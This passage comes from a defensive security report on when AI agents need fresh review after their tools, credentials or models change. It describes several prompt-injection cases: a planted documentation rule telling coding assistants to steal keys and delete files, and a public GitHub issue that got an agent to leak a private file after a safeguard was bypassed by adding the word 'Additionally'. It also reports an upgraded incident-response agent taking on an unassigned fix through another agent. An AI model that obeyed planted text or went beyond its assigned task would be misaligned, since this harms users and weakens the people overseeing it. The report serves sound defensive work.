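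The harness has to check whether a tool's definition has changed before the model reads it. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented a scanner that hashes tool descriptions to detect changes, but the scanner runs only when someone starts it, so a changed definition can reach the model before the next scan detects the change.

Suppose the documentation agent's connector has two approved tools, one that searches for pages and one that opens a page. The table shows four ways the supplier might update the connector.

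| Supplier's update | Result of the comparison | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a third tool that edits pages | No stored hash for the new tool | The harness withholds the new tool, and the agent carries on with the other two |
| Gives the page-opening tool an optional input that posts a comment on the page | Mismatch | The agent cannot open pages until someone reviews the change |
| Rewords "Opens a page" as "Opens and displays a page" | Mismatch | The agent cannot open pages until someone reviews the change |
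| Alters the server so that opening a page also posts a comment, with the same definition | Match | The agent continues as before |

The first two updates turn a read-only connector into one that can write, which would break D3. The second is easier to overlook, because the tool keeps its name and the new input is optional.

Whether the edit would succeed depends on which credential the tool uses. Under D4, the agent's own token can only read, so the documentation server would refuse an edit made with it. But the connector might use a credential that belongs to the supplier, which D4 does not cover. The reviewer therefore has to read the new definition and find out which credential the tool uses. If nobody needs the editing tool, the harness can keep withholding it, and the rest of the policy can stay the same.

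The third update shows that pinning can require approval for trivial changes. After Cursor's fix, for example, even an added space in the configuration triggers a new approval prompt. A harness can avoid this prompt by standardizing the spacing before it computes the hash, but it cannot safely ignore changes in wording, because a rug pull may consist entirely of new wording.

The work this creates depends on how many tools an agent has and how often their suppliers edit them. In a hypothetical deployment with 50 tools whose definitions each change twice a year, the team would see 100 mismatches a year, or about two a week. A team can measure the rate for its own suppliers by running the comparison for a month or two without blocking anything.

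Pinning does little to stop an attack if the people who receive these alerts approve them by habit. Before their user study, Li and colleagues asked the 16 participants how they handled permission prompts. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them, and only three read them carefully. The sample is small, but the test Willison reported supports the same conclusion. Alerts about mismatches should probably go to whoever approved the tool, because the person using the agent mainly wants to finish a task.

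### Tying credentials to the tool list

Pinning works only if the harness does the comparison. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a version called capability binding, in which the comparison controls access to credentials. Each agent has a signed certificate that names its model and contains a hash of its complete tool list. When the agent wants to use a credential, a verifier hashes the current tool list and allows access only if

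H(current tools) = H(tools in the certificate)

If anyone adds, removes or alters a tool, the agent loses access to its credentials until a person or organization authorizes it again. If the repository agent's push tool changed, the agent would get no token and could not push, even if the harness had ignored the change. The hash leaves out conversations and memory, so the agent can learn as it works without losing access, but the check would not detect a harmful instruction in its saved notes.

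Zhou tested the system in a group of five research agents that used Claude models. It detected all seven staged attacks, two of which involved tools. In one, an agent acquired a tool that its certificate did not list, and in the other, an attacker replaced the code of an approved tool. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

The system raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks, which shows that it doesn't interrupt an unchanged agent. But this result provides little evidence about how much disruption harmless updates would cause. By design, any update that alters the hash cuts off the agent's access, even if the update is harmless.

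Capability binding could also catch the fourth update in the table, but only for some tools. For an open-source tool, Zhou hashes the source code, so new code produces a new hash even when the definition stays the same. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and input format, so the supplier of a connector could make the fourth update without affecting the certificate. The verifier also needs an accurate tool list, and a compromised harness might present the old one.

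### When an agent's permissions grow

Comparing tool definitions does not reveal when a credential has been broadened, such as when an engineer extends a repository token to every repository. To catch this, software has to check the agent's permissions for each tool or the actions it takes.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model write an agent's policy but not expand it alone. The policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which inputs. The model drafts it from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a new policy P′ replaces the old policy P, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether

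A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows. If this holds, the new policy is a narrowing and takes effect immediately. If P′ allows even one call that P did not, it is an expansion and needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in a certain email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The task in the email is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and send Slack messages. This is an expansion, so someone has to approve it. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver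 classifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. But Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically in these runs, to imitate a careless user, so the results don't show whether approval helps. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy stayed fixed, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

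Most of the protection therefore came from the first policy, which the model writes before reading anything from an attacker. Approval stopped the last few successful attacks and was rarely needed, because only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions. The main tests used the older model GPT-4o and the benchmarks' own attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed how far attack success rates can rise when attackers adapt.

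*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for relying on prompt engineering to keep the model's updates safe, and suggests having a second model, isolated from the agent, evaluate them. The solver partly addresses this objection, because a deceived model can propose an expansion but can't put it into effect. However, the solver only compares the new policy with the old one, so it doesn't detect when the old one was already too broad. In the example, the agent could have sent Slack messages to anyone until the policy narrowed. Similarly, a rule that lets the documentation agent open pages with any inputs would also allow the new comment input. Progent therefore does not replace pinning.

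ConLeash, Li and colleagues' system, asks the user to set the limits. It examines each call on its way to a tool server and identifies where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs something. If all four fall within a boundary the user has already approved, the call goes through. Otherwise ConLeash asks the user, who can approve only that call or a somewhat wider boundary. For example, ConLeash will ask a user who has let an agent search a sales folder before the agent can search the whole home directory with the same tool.

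Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences that a language model generated and the researchers reviewed. ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which 291 of 1,435 calls crossed a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of them. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges whether each action is risky, stopped six, and standing approvals for a whole tool stopped none.

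The comparison with Auto mode is biased toward ConLeash, because the researchers labeled the crossings by ConLeash's own definition and Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not new ones. The zero for standing approvals is more informative. Under such an approval, an agent allowed to delete a folder in one project can delete folders in every other project it can reach, without asking anyone for approval.

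Users may also make better decisions when the questions are more precise. In the user study, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but the ConLeash approvals applied only within a boundary. The current version is slow because a language model takes nearly five seconds to classify each call. Li and colleagues also assume that tool servers are not malicious, so ConLeash does not defend against rug pulls.

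Such a check could detect the repository agent's broader token only when the agent first tried to use it on another repository. Until then, the team would not know that the agent had broader permissions than R4 allows. The check would also never run for an attacker using a stolen token.

### Declared and undeclared changes

A team could also keep one record of everything that determines what an agent can do, and compare each new version with the last. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes such a record. It extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. The record covers the agent's model, tools, permissions, credentials, memory and data sources, as well as which actions need approval, how the agent works with other agents, and what gets logged.

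Dutta and Moharir filled in this record for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, expanding a permission, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their software detected all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

This was an easy test, because the researchers wrote every change into the file that the software compares. They acknowledge that the result covers only declared changes and that the record depends on accurate declarations. In a company, the engineer who replaces a token may never open the file, and the software would then compare two identical versions. All 33 changes affected the agent's power or oversight, so the test doesn't measure how often harmless edits would raise an alarm.

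The experiment also suggests that software should not decide alone which changes are serious. Dutta and Moharir scored the agents' risk with two formulas, which ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave them the same risk label only 46% of the time. If a rule called for a review whenever an agent's label reached "High", the agents it selected would therefore depend heavily on the choice of formula.

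The record is more useful if software also compares it with the systems it describes. For the repository agent, a nightly job could fetch the token's scope, the branch rules, the member list and the automated jobs that start from branches from the repository host. It could also fetch the tool definitions, then compare everything with the record. This would detect the broader token before the agent used it. It would also detect a new deployment job, which R5 rules out but which wouldn't appear in any tool definition or certificate. The job needs read access to all these settings, and it can't determine who wrote the text inside an approved dependency.

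Comparing records still does not reveal new behavior behind an unchanged definition. The team can look for this only by testing what the tool does. Zhou has a method for a similar problem, in which someone secretly replaces an agent's model: the verifier reruns recorded prompts and compares the answers. If the answers agree in n independent tests, then with confidence 1 − α the share of prompts on which the replacement would answer differently is at most

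1 − α^(1/n)

At 99% confidence, 100 tests without a difference give a limit of 4.5%, and 500 tests give 0.9%.

The same calculation applies to a remote tool. The documentation agent's team could open 100 test pages through the connector and then check each one for comments that nobody wrote. If the team found none, the connector might still be posting comments on up to 4.5% of pages, or 450 pages a month for an agent that opens 10,000. This limit holds only if the test pages resemble the real ones and the server can't tell them apart. A dishonest supplier could make the connector misbehave only on certain dates or on pages about salaries.

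Tests like these also can't show what the supplier does with the data it receives. The connector could return the right page every time and still keep a copy of every question. So the team has to limit in advance which pages and questions reach the supplier and what the connector's credential can open.

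## Cases in which contributors, credentials or the model changed the risk

An honest supplier can still pass an attacker's text to an agent if its tool returns material that other people wrote. The team could test such a tool repeatedly and find nothing wrong, because the danger appears only when somebody plants the text. In early 2026, researchers found this weakness in a documentation service that many coding agents use.

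### Instructions inside library documentation

Context7, run by Upstash, is an MCP server that gives coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code current documentation for software libraries. Its two tools find a library and fetch its documentation, and neither can change anything. A developer who connected an assistant to it probably thought of it as a reference work, much as the documentation agent's team thinks of its search tool under D3.

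This view left out some of the contributors. People who published a library on Context7 could also write "Custom Rules", which advise AI assistants on how to use the library. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the server delivered these rules exactly as submitted, and that an attacker could register a library with a GitHub account. The researchers at the security company Noma Security, who named the flaw ContextCrush, said an attacker could also manipulate the popularity and trust scores that make a library look credible.

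In the test, a planted rule contained instructions for the assistant to look for files that hold passwords and keys, send the contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then delete local files as a supposed cleanup. Context7's own tools only delivered this text, and the assistant carried out the instructions with access it already had on the developer's machine.

NIST's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, includes a rating of ContextCrush by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck rated it medium, at 6.4 out of 10, although Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. The scoring system rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems. VulnCheck rated the harm to Context7 itself as none, and the harm to connected systems as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A reviewer who considers only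 what a documentation server can do would therefore rate the harm as none.

Noma reported the flaw on February 18, and on February 23 Upstash deployed a fix that sanitizes the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Sanitizing the rules gives limited protection, because even a legitimate rule is an instruction to the agent. The database entry appeared on August 18, almost six months after the fix, so a team that relies on such entries would not have learned until then that its agents had been exposed.

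If both example agents had used Context7, a planted rule could have made the documentation agent recommend an unsafe command, but that agent has no files to delete and no keys beyond a read-only token. The same attack could have done more harm through the repository agent. Its network limits under R7 might not have prevented data theft, since the attacker in Noma's test received the data in a repository. If that repository is on the same host as the company's own code, the host's address has to be on the approved list. R4 would stop the agent's token from writing to the attacker's repository, but the attacker could include another token in the planted text.

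Pinning the tool definitions would not have helped either, because the planted text arrived in the tool's results. Every definition would still have matched its stored hash, whereas in a rug pull the definition itself changes.

### A public issue and a private file

In February 2026, GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent inside GitHub Actions, its system for automated jobs. A maintainer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent starts when a chosen event occurs, such as someone assigning an issue. In July, Levi's *GitLost* described how Noma had used a public issue to make such an agent publish a private file.

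The workflow's settings, which mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces, gave it read access to its own repository and allowed it to write only a comment. The agent also had a separate credential that could read other repositories in the same organization, including a private one. Somebody reviewing the settings file could fairly have missed this risk and concluded that a hijacked agent would at worst post an unwanted comment.

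In June, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could run on a built-in token, so teams no longer had to store a long-lived one. But GitHub says workflows that read other repositories still need a personal access token, a key that a user creates by hand, with access to those repositories.

Noma wrote its issue as a note from a vice president of sales, with three numbered items. In the last item, it asked for the contents of a file in the private repository, and the agent posted them in a public comment. *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that GitHub's safeguards blocked this request on its own but allowed it when it began with "Additionally". The leaked file held two lines of text, but the same request would have worked for anything else the credential could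 read.

GitHub has the agent propose a comment and a separate job post it, which limits the agent to the types of action on its list. According to mcp.directory, nothing in the configuration checked whether the comment contained text from another repository. Zhang and Zhang's theorem has the same gap, because reading the file and posting a comment were both permitted effects. Researchers had demonstrated this combination of reading and posting on GitHub's MCP server more than a year earlier, as Willison reported in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

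Several developers objected that this was not a flaw in GitHub, because the researchers had created the broad token themselves, against GitHub's advice to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible. The workflow also ran only when someone assigned the issue, so a real attacker would need to find an organization where staff or software assign strangers' issues. mcp.directory agrees about the token but replies that any demonstration requires setting up the conditions first, and it guesses that some real organizations have the same setup.

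The objection is a good reason not to assume that every user of Agentic Workflows was exposed, but whose fault the setup is matters little for a security analysis. Levi told SC Media that the danger came from an agent whose permissions covered several repositories while its input came from a public one. The permissions and the public input could each pass a review if considered separately.

GitHub released no code fix. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added it, while Callahan (2026) wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the risky setup. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma's advice to users includes cutting permissions to the minimum and restricting what agents can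 post in public.

Noma tested the attack on its own repositories, so no outsider lost anything. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed a real attack by September 7. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on October 28, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). Agents now have read-only access by default, and separate jobs do the writing. However, *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (InfoQ, 2026) notes that these protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs.

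### Choosing whose text the agent reads

GitHub also offers a control over contributors called integrity filtering. A gateway between the agent and GitHub checks each issue, comment and code change that the agent requests, and removes anything below a minimum integrity level before the model reads it. An item's level depends on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter does not look for suspicious wording, because attackers can always reword their text.

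The five levels, from most to least trusted, are merged, approved, unapproved, none and blocked. An author's status sets an item's starting level only in public repositories. In a private repository, every item counts as at least approved unless its author is on the block list. The table shows how the rules in GitHub's reference documentation apply to some common items.

| Item | Level in a private repository | Level in a public repository |
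|---|---|---|
| Code merged into the main branch, whoever wrote it | Merged | Merged |
| Issue by an owner, member or collaborator | Approved | Approved |
| Comment by someone who has contributed code but has no such role | Approved | Unapproved |
| Issue by someone with no connection to the repository | Cannot occur, as outsiders have no access | None |
| Anything by a user on the block list | Blocked | Blocked |

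If nobody sets a minimum for a public repository, GitHub defaults to "approved", so the agent receives only what people with a formal role have written or endorsed. Private repositories have no filter by default.

Suppose the company makes the repository agent's private repository public. R2 fails immediately, because anyone with an account can now open an issue. If the team has never set a minimum, the default takes effect and strangers' issues do not reach the agent. But if an engineer once set the minimum to "none" while experimenting, that setting overrides the default and the agent reads everything anyone writes there. The setting made no difference while the repository was private, because every item in it counted as approved. The workflow file does not change when the repository becomes public, so comparing versions of it would not reveal the new risk.

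The agent's push access also becomes more useful to an attacker, because other people may now install the code. If the agent's token can access a second, private repository, the company has recreated the conditions of GitLost through two decisions that may have been made months apart.

Lowering the minimum in a public repository has a similar effect, and each step down also gives attackers more attempts. GitHub suggests "unapproved" for agents that sort incoming issues, because those agents need community input. This level admits first-time contributors as well as people who have contributed code before, so an attacker may need little more than an account with some history. At "none", the agent reads content from everyone, and GitHub advises against applying the agent's output without review.

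Settings other than the level also change who the contributors are. A team can name trusted users, whose text then counts as approved, or choose a label that raises any issue carrying it to the approved level. Another option lets a maintainer's thumbs-up or heart do the same, so a maintainer who only meant to be friendly could clear a stranger's comment for the agent to read. An administrator can also add trusted users for the whole organization through a central variable, without editing any workflow.

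The gateway logs every item it removes, along with the author and the reason. A team that wants to lower the minimum can therefore review those items first.

GitHub Next acknowledges two limits. The system tracks where private data came from but doesn't yet stop that data from leaving, so the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything written from it counts as approved. It is unclear whether the filter would have stopped GitLost. Noma's configuration took the minimum level from a variable, and an issue written by the repository's owner, for instance, would have counted as approved at any level. At the default level, a real outsider would probably have found the attack harder than Noma did.

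### A triage agent and the publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an automated job in which Claude read each new issue and replied. Cline's *Post-mortem* states that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. Its credential looked safe enough because it could read the repository and write to issues but not push code. Other jobs held the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline.

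These jobs were not fully separated. GitHub keeps a cache of files that automated jobs can reuse, and the job that published Cline's nightly test version loaded files from the same cache that the triage job could write to. Someone who hijacked the triage agent could leave altered files there, and the nightly job would later run them with access to the publishing tokens. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, adds in *Clinejection* that the tokens for the nightly version could also publish the regular one.

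In November 2025, a month before Cline added the agent, GitHub began clearing out overfull caches immediately instead of once a day. Khan writes that such attacks were much harder before this change. Few teams would list a supplier's storage policy among the assumptions behind an agent's security analysis.

The repository agent's assumptions would not have covered this path. R4 limits the agent's own token, which Cline had also done. Under R5, no job with access to secrets starts from the agent's branch, but Cline's release job ran on a schedule, and the risk came from the files it loaded. The owners of the repository agent would have to check what other jobs read as well as what triggers them.

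Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried several times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he made the flaw public on February 9. It then removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Cline checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed token.

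On February 10 Khan received an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and forwarded it to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. On February 17, eight days after the agent was removed, somebody used a token that still worked to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program.

That version silently installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on the machines of people who downloaded it. The version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline describes OpenClaw as harmless and says that nobody accessed user data. The effect on users was mild, but a more malicious intruder could have used the same token to publish malware.

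It is less certain that the intruder got the token through the triage agent. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository, where it worked every time. He also found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release job between January 31 and February 3, which suggest that someone had tampered with the cache. But he writes that it is unclear how the intruder got in, and calls the triage agent only the most obvious path. Cline's account explains how the attack could have worked and describes the use of the exposed token, but gives no evidence connecting the two. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the intruder "reportedly" exploited the agent, which seems the right degree of confidence.

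Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and its release job no longer uses a long-lived npm token. After replacing a credential, staff now have to test that the old one has stopped working. Any future triage agent will be read-only and have no shell.

GitHub, too, now lets administrators separate the right to write code from the right to run automated jobs, as Smith (2026) reported in September in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*. That would help the repository agent's team enforce R5, but it would probably not have protected Cline, whose release job ran every night as intended.

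### A newer model in the same job

After its move from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's incident-response agent started asking another agent for code, though nobody had attacked it. Clinton's team had approved the agent partly because only an insider or someone with a stolen account could plant an instruction in its logs or Slack channels. The logs contained no personal data, and the agent could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems.

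The team later read the agent's written reasoning in the logs. The agent had noted that its assigned work was finished and that the responsible person had not arrived, then considered fixing the problem itself. It could not write code, so it turned to a second agent that could.

The unwritten premise that failed was that a Slack message only informs people. Opus 4 had never used a Slack message to get production code changed.

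Clinton writes that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, "the agent-specific risk is near zero and you should move quickly." His own agent took in no untrusted content and still took on a task that nobody had given it. His statement is defensible if it refers only to attackers, who have little chance if they can't get text to the agent, but it is too broad for agents in general because a model can exceed its task authority without any outside influence. Clinton's question about blast radius covers this risk, but a team that follows his advice to move quickly may never reach that question.

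Clinton points out, more reassuringly, that the limits on access held. The first agent still could not touch the code, and the second could only submit a change for review. He advises setting limits on access and actions, and never relying on what the current model seems unable to do.

This is good advice, and the episode gives it some support. The episode is weaker evidence for the review step, since nobody reports that the proposed fix was bad. Testing whether reviewers would catch a harmful fix would require submitting one, ideally under the time pressure of a real outage. Clinton had also expected monitoring to reveal anything unexpected within minutes. He mentions people reading the logs later but no alert, perhaps because the agent was supposed to send Slack messages.

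Anthropic reports no harm and did not remove the behavior. Agents there now regularly ask each other for fixes during incidents while people watch. The new model therefore led to a wider approval, which is a good result of reviewing a policy.

How this applies to the example agents depends on who or what reads their output. A more capable model in the documentation agent can write a better or a more misleading answer, but it cannot ask anyone for help. The repository agent can write text to a branch, and if another agent reads that branch, a new model might discover that it can make requests of that agent through code comments, even though R3 and R4 remain true.

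### Frequency and the changes that did no harm

A team can't estimate from these four accounts how common such cases are. Noma, which found two of the flaws, sells security products for agents. Khan works on the kind of attack he found at Cline, and Clinton was writing to encourage other companies to adopt agents. All of them chose cases that they considered instructive. Nobody has published the number of organizations that give an agent a cross-repository token and let it read public issues, so even a complete list of GitLost victims would not be enough to calculate a rate.

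The lack of known victims is somewhat more reassuring for GitLost than for ContextCrush, provided someone has looked for signs of an attack. An attacker who used GitLost as Noma did would leave the stolen text in a public comment, where others could find it. An attack using ContextCrush would leave signs on individual developers' machines and in the attacker's repository.

The larger gap is in changes that did no harm, because hardly anyone writes about them. Clinton mentions that the incident-response agent became more capable with each model release, but describes only one upgrade in detail. Suppose 1,000 teams each move an agent to a new model, two of the moves end badly, and one of those two teams publishes an account. Readers learn of one bad upgrade but can't tell whether 1,000 teams upgraded or only ten.

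Whether a team should review every upgrade depends partly on how often upgrades cause failures. If each review takes two working days, reviewing 1,000 upgrades to catch two bad ones takes 2,000 days, or 1,000 days for each bad upgrade. That could be worthwhile for agents that publish software to millions of people, but it would be absurd for agents that answer questions about travel expenses. If two out of ten upgrades were bad, reviewing them all would take ten days for each bad one, and almost any team should do it.

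Cases are better for finding attack paths that a team had not thought of, such as a shared cache or a setting that lies dormant until a repository becomes public, than for estimating how often changes cause problems. To estimate that, a team has to record every change to its agents and note whether a review found anything, including the uneventful changes, which it will be most tempted to leave out.

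## Existing rules on when a change requires a new review

Some organizations already have to record their changes, including those that cause no problems. For example, companies that sell cloud services to the US government must keep records of how they evaluated each potentially significant change. This is one of a number of rules, many of them older than AI agents, about when an existing approval is no longer sufficient. These rules show what institutions require, but showing that the requirements work would take a count of the harmful changes that each rule caught and missed.

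The rules are easiest to compare when applied to a single change. Suppose the repository agent started with a read-only token, and its team now wants to let it push to any branch except the main one, with the safeguards in R4, R5 and R7 in place. Few of these rules would legally bind a company that runs such an agent for its own use, so most of the comparison is by analogy.

### A change that affects the security posture

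NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, whose current revision was published in December 2018, describes how US federal agencies approve their computer systems. A senior official, called the authorizing official, decides whether the agency can accept the risk of running a system. The approval can have an end date. If the agency monitors the system thoroughly, the official can instead give an ongoing authorization, which needs no end date but depends on regular reports about the system's condition.

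A significant change is one of the events that can reopen a system's approval. NIST defines it as a change "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Examples include upgraded applications, new business functions and changes to security controls, but these count only when they meet the definition. Each agency sets its own criteria for applying the definition.

Other events on NIST's list don't change the system, such as credible information that someone is targeting the organization, a new authorizing official, or serious problems with monitoring. Teams that run agents could adopt the last two. If the engineer who approved the repository agent leaves, a successor who has to sign off on the risk will probably reread the assumptions. If the nightly comparison of the agent's record with the host's settings stops running, the team no longer knows whether R3,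 R4 and R5 hold.

Giving the agent push rights would almost certainly count as a significant change, because an agent that could only read shared code could now alter it. The authorizing official would decide this using a risk assessment or an analysis of the change's impact. The new assessment covers only the controls that the change affects, and NIST encourages agencies to reuse earlier results. The team would test the token's scope and the branch rules but could keep its old results for the test machine's network limits.

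Two requirements in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards, apply in the meantime. CM-4 requires an agency to analyze the security impact of a change before making it. CM-3 requires the agency to decide which types of change need approval, to consider the analysis when approving or rejecting each such proposal, and to keep a record. NIST updated the catalog in August 2025 without altering either requirement. Under these rules, the repository agent could keep reading code with its old token but would not receive the new one until someone approved it.

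How strictly CM-3 applies depends on how much harm a breach of the system could do. NIST groups its safeguards into low, moderate and high baselines, and CSF Tools' *CM-3* shows which parts of the requirement belong to each. The moderate and high baselines include testing before a change becomes final, but only the high baseline includes software that blocks a change until someone approves it. No baseline includes a regular search for unauthorized changes. An agency could follow this control at the moderate level, review every change that engineers propose, and never look for unapproved changes. Other controls may fill the gap, but unapproved changes are the likelier problem for an agent, since an engineer who broadens an access token's permissions to finish a job rarely files a proposal first.

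CM-3 also doesn't require a review for types of change that the agency left off its list. If the list includes tokens but not wiki membership, contractors could start editing the documentation agent's pages without any review.

NIST also allows one approval to cover many copies of a system, which would suit a company with an agent in each of 40 repositories. The copies must match in software, configuration, the information they handle and how they process it, and an official at each site must still accept the risk. If one of the 40 teams lets customers file issues, its agent no longer meets the conditions the shared approval was based on, even though it runs the same software as the others.

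### Notice instead of permission

FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to require providers to ask permission before making a significant change. *Delivering Significant Change*, FedRAMP's February 2026 announcement, describes this requirement as one of the main historical reasons companies built separate government versions of their services. FedRAMP now lets providers notify their customers instead.

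FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the detailed rules. Providers have been able to adopt them since July. In January 2027 they become compulsory, with grace periods, for services that already hold a certification. The provider sorts each significant change into one of four types.

| Type of change | An example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Refreshing access tokens, updating firewall rules | No notice |
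| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customer data to new services | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects customer data in a different way | Notify at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, then after finishing and after verification |
| Certification class change | Changing the impact level of the whole service | Undergo a new assessment |

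Suppose a provider offers the repository agent as part of a certified service where agencies keep their code. Giving the agent push rights seems to be a transformative change, because an agent that could only read the code could now change it. Customers would then get six weeks' notice, and the agent would keep its read-only token until the change began. But the provider could also argue that pushing improves an existing feature, which would make the change adaptive. Customers might then not hear about it until two weeks after it was finished. The provider's choice of category shifts the notice by about eight weeks, and the provider doesn't need approval for either category.

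FedRAMP has some safeguards against providers choosing a change category for convenience. Each notice must explain the category, include an impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. The provider must also let FedRAMP inspect its evaluations on request. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes. In an emergency, however, a provider may make even a transformative change before supplying the notices and assessment.

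Both routine examples in the table could hide a serious change to an agent. Refreshing a token is harmless if the scope stays the same, but an engineer who swaps the repository agent's token for one that covers every repository could log the swap as a refresh. A new firewall rule could remove the network limits in R7. FedRAMP says an activity must happen regularly to count as routine, which should exclude an unusual token. But a reviewer who sees only "refresh" in a log cannot tell whether the scope changed, so the log should record the old and new scope.

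The adaptive category has a similar weakness when the change is a new model. FedRAMP expects the provider to verify existing functions after an adaptive change. Anthropic's incident-response agent would have passed such a check even after it began asking another agent for code.

FedRAMP took its definition of a significant change from NIST's framework in 2025 and linked the provider's evaluation to CM-4 in October 2026. The two regimes therefore use the same test, but its consequences differ. Under NIST's framework, an official accountable for the risk can refuse the push token. Under FedRAMP's rules, the provider decides, and the main remedy for a customer that disagrees is to reconsider its own authorization of the service.

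### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU's AI Act both let a developer get some changes accepted in advance, much as a transition envelope does.

A 2022 law lets the maker of a medical device include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker needs no new application to release a change that follows it. The maker judges whether a change fits the plan and keeps the test results as evidence. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application, and the maker may sell only the old version until the FDA clears the new one.

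The repository agent's team could write a similar plan into its first approval. The plan could let the agent push once tests show that the host rejects its writes to the main branch and that no job with access to secrets starts from its branches. The agent could start pushing the same day the tests pass. If the plan doesn't mention pushing, the team needs a new review. The FDA also expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so such a plan probably couldn't allow an agent approved only to explain code to start writing it.

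The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a provider releases a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the assessed purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Many providers carry out the assessment themselves, but some systems need an outside body. The provider must wait for the new assessment before releasing the modified version, but can keep the old version in use.

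An internal coding agent would normally fall outside the Act's high-risk category. If the Act's test did apply, giving the agent push rights would not be a substantial modification if the provider had planned for and documented the change. Even an unplanned change might not count, since the provider could argue that a person still reviews every merge and that the agent's purpose is still to fix bugs. That conclusion would be harder to reach under NIST's definition, because the agent's access has clearly changed.

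Approving a change in advance saves time but can create a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because conditions may change between the approval and the change itself. The tests in the plan therefore have to run when the agent gains the new rights, not when the plan is written.

### Advice written for agents

The checklist for security chiefs at the end of OpenAI's August guide recommends a review when agents gain "new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments" that could change their impact. The guide also advises blocking a newly exposed action until the appropriate owner has reviewed it. Push rights, for example, would count as a new tool action, so they would stay blocked until the owner decided whether to allow them. The agent could keep using its existing tools in the meantime.

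The guide recommends that reviewers see the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination, because they can learn very little from a request to "connect GitHub". Reviewers should also test the new action together with the old ones, because a shell and unrestricted network access are more dangerous in combination. If a supplier runs the agent, the customer should find out what evidence the supplier can provide. Relying on the supplier's evidence could limit a review considerably, because a customer can't test a branch rule or a sandbox it can't access.

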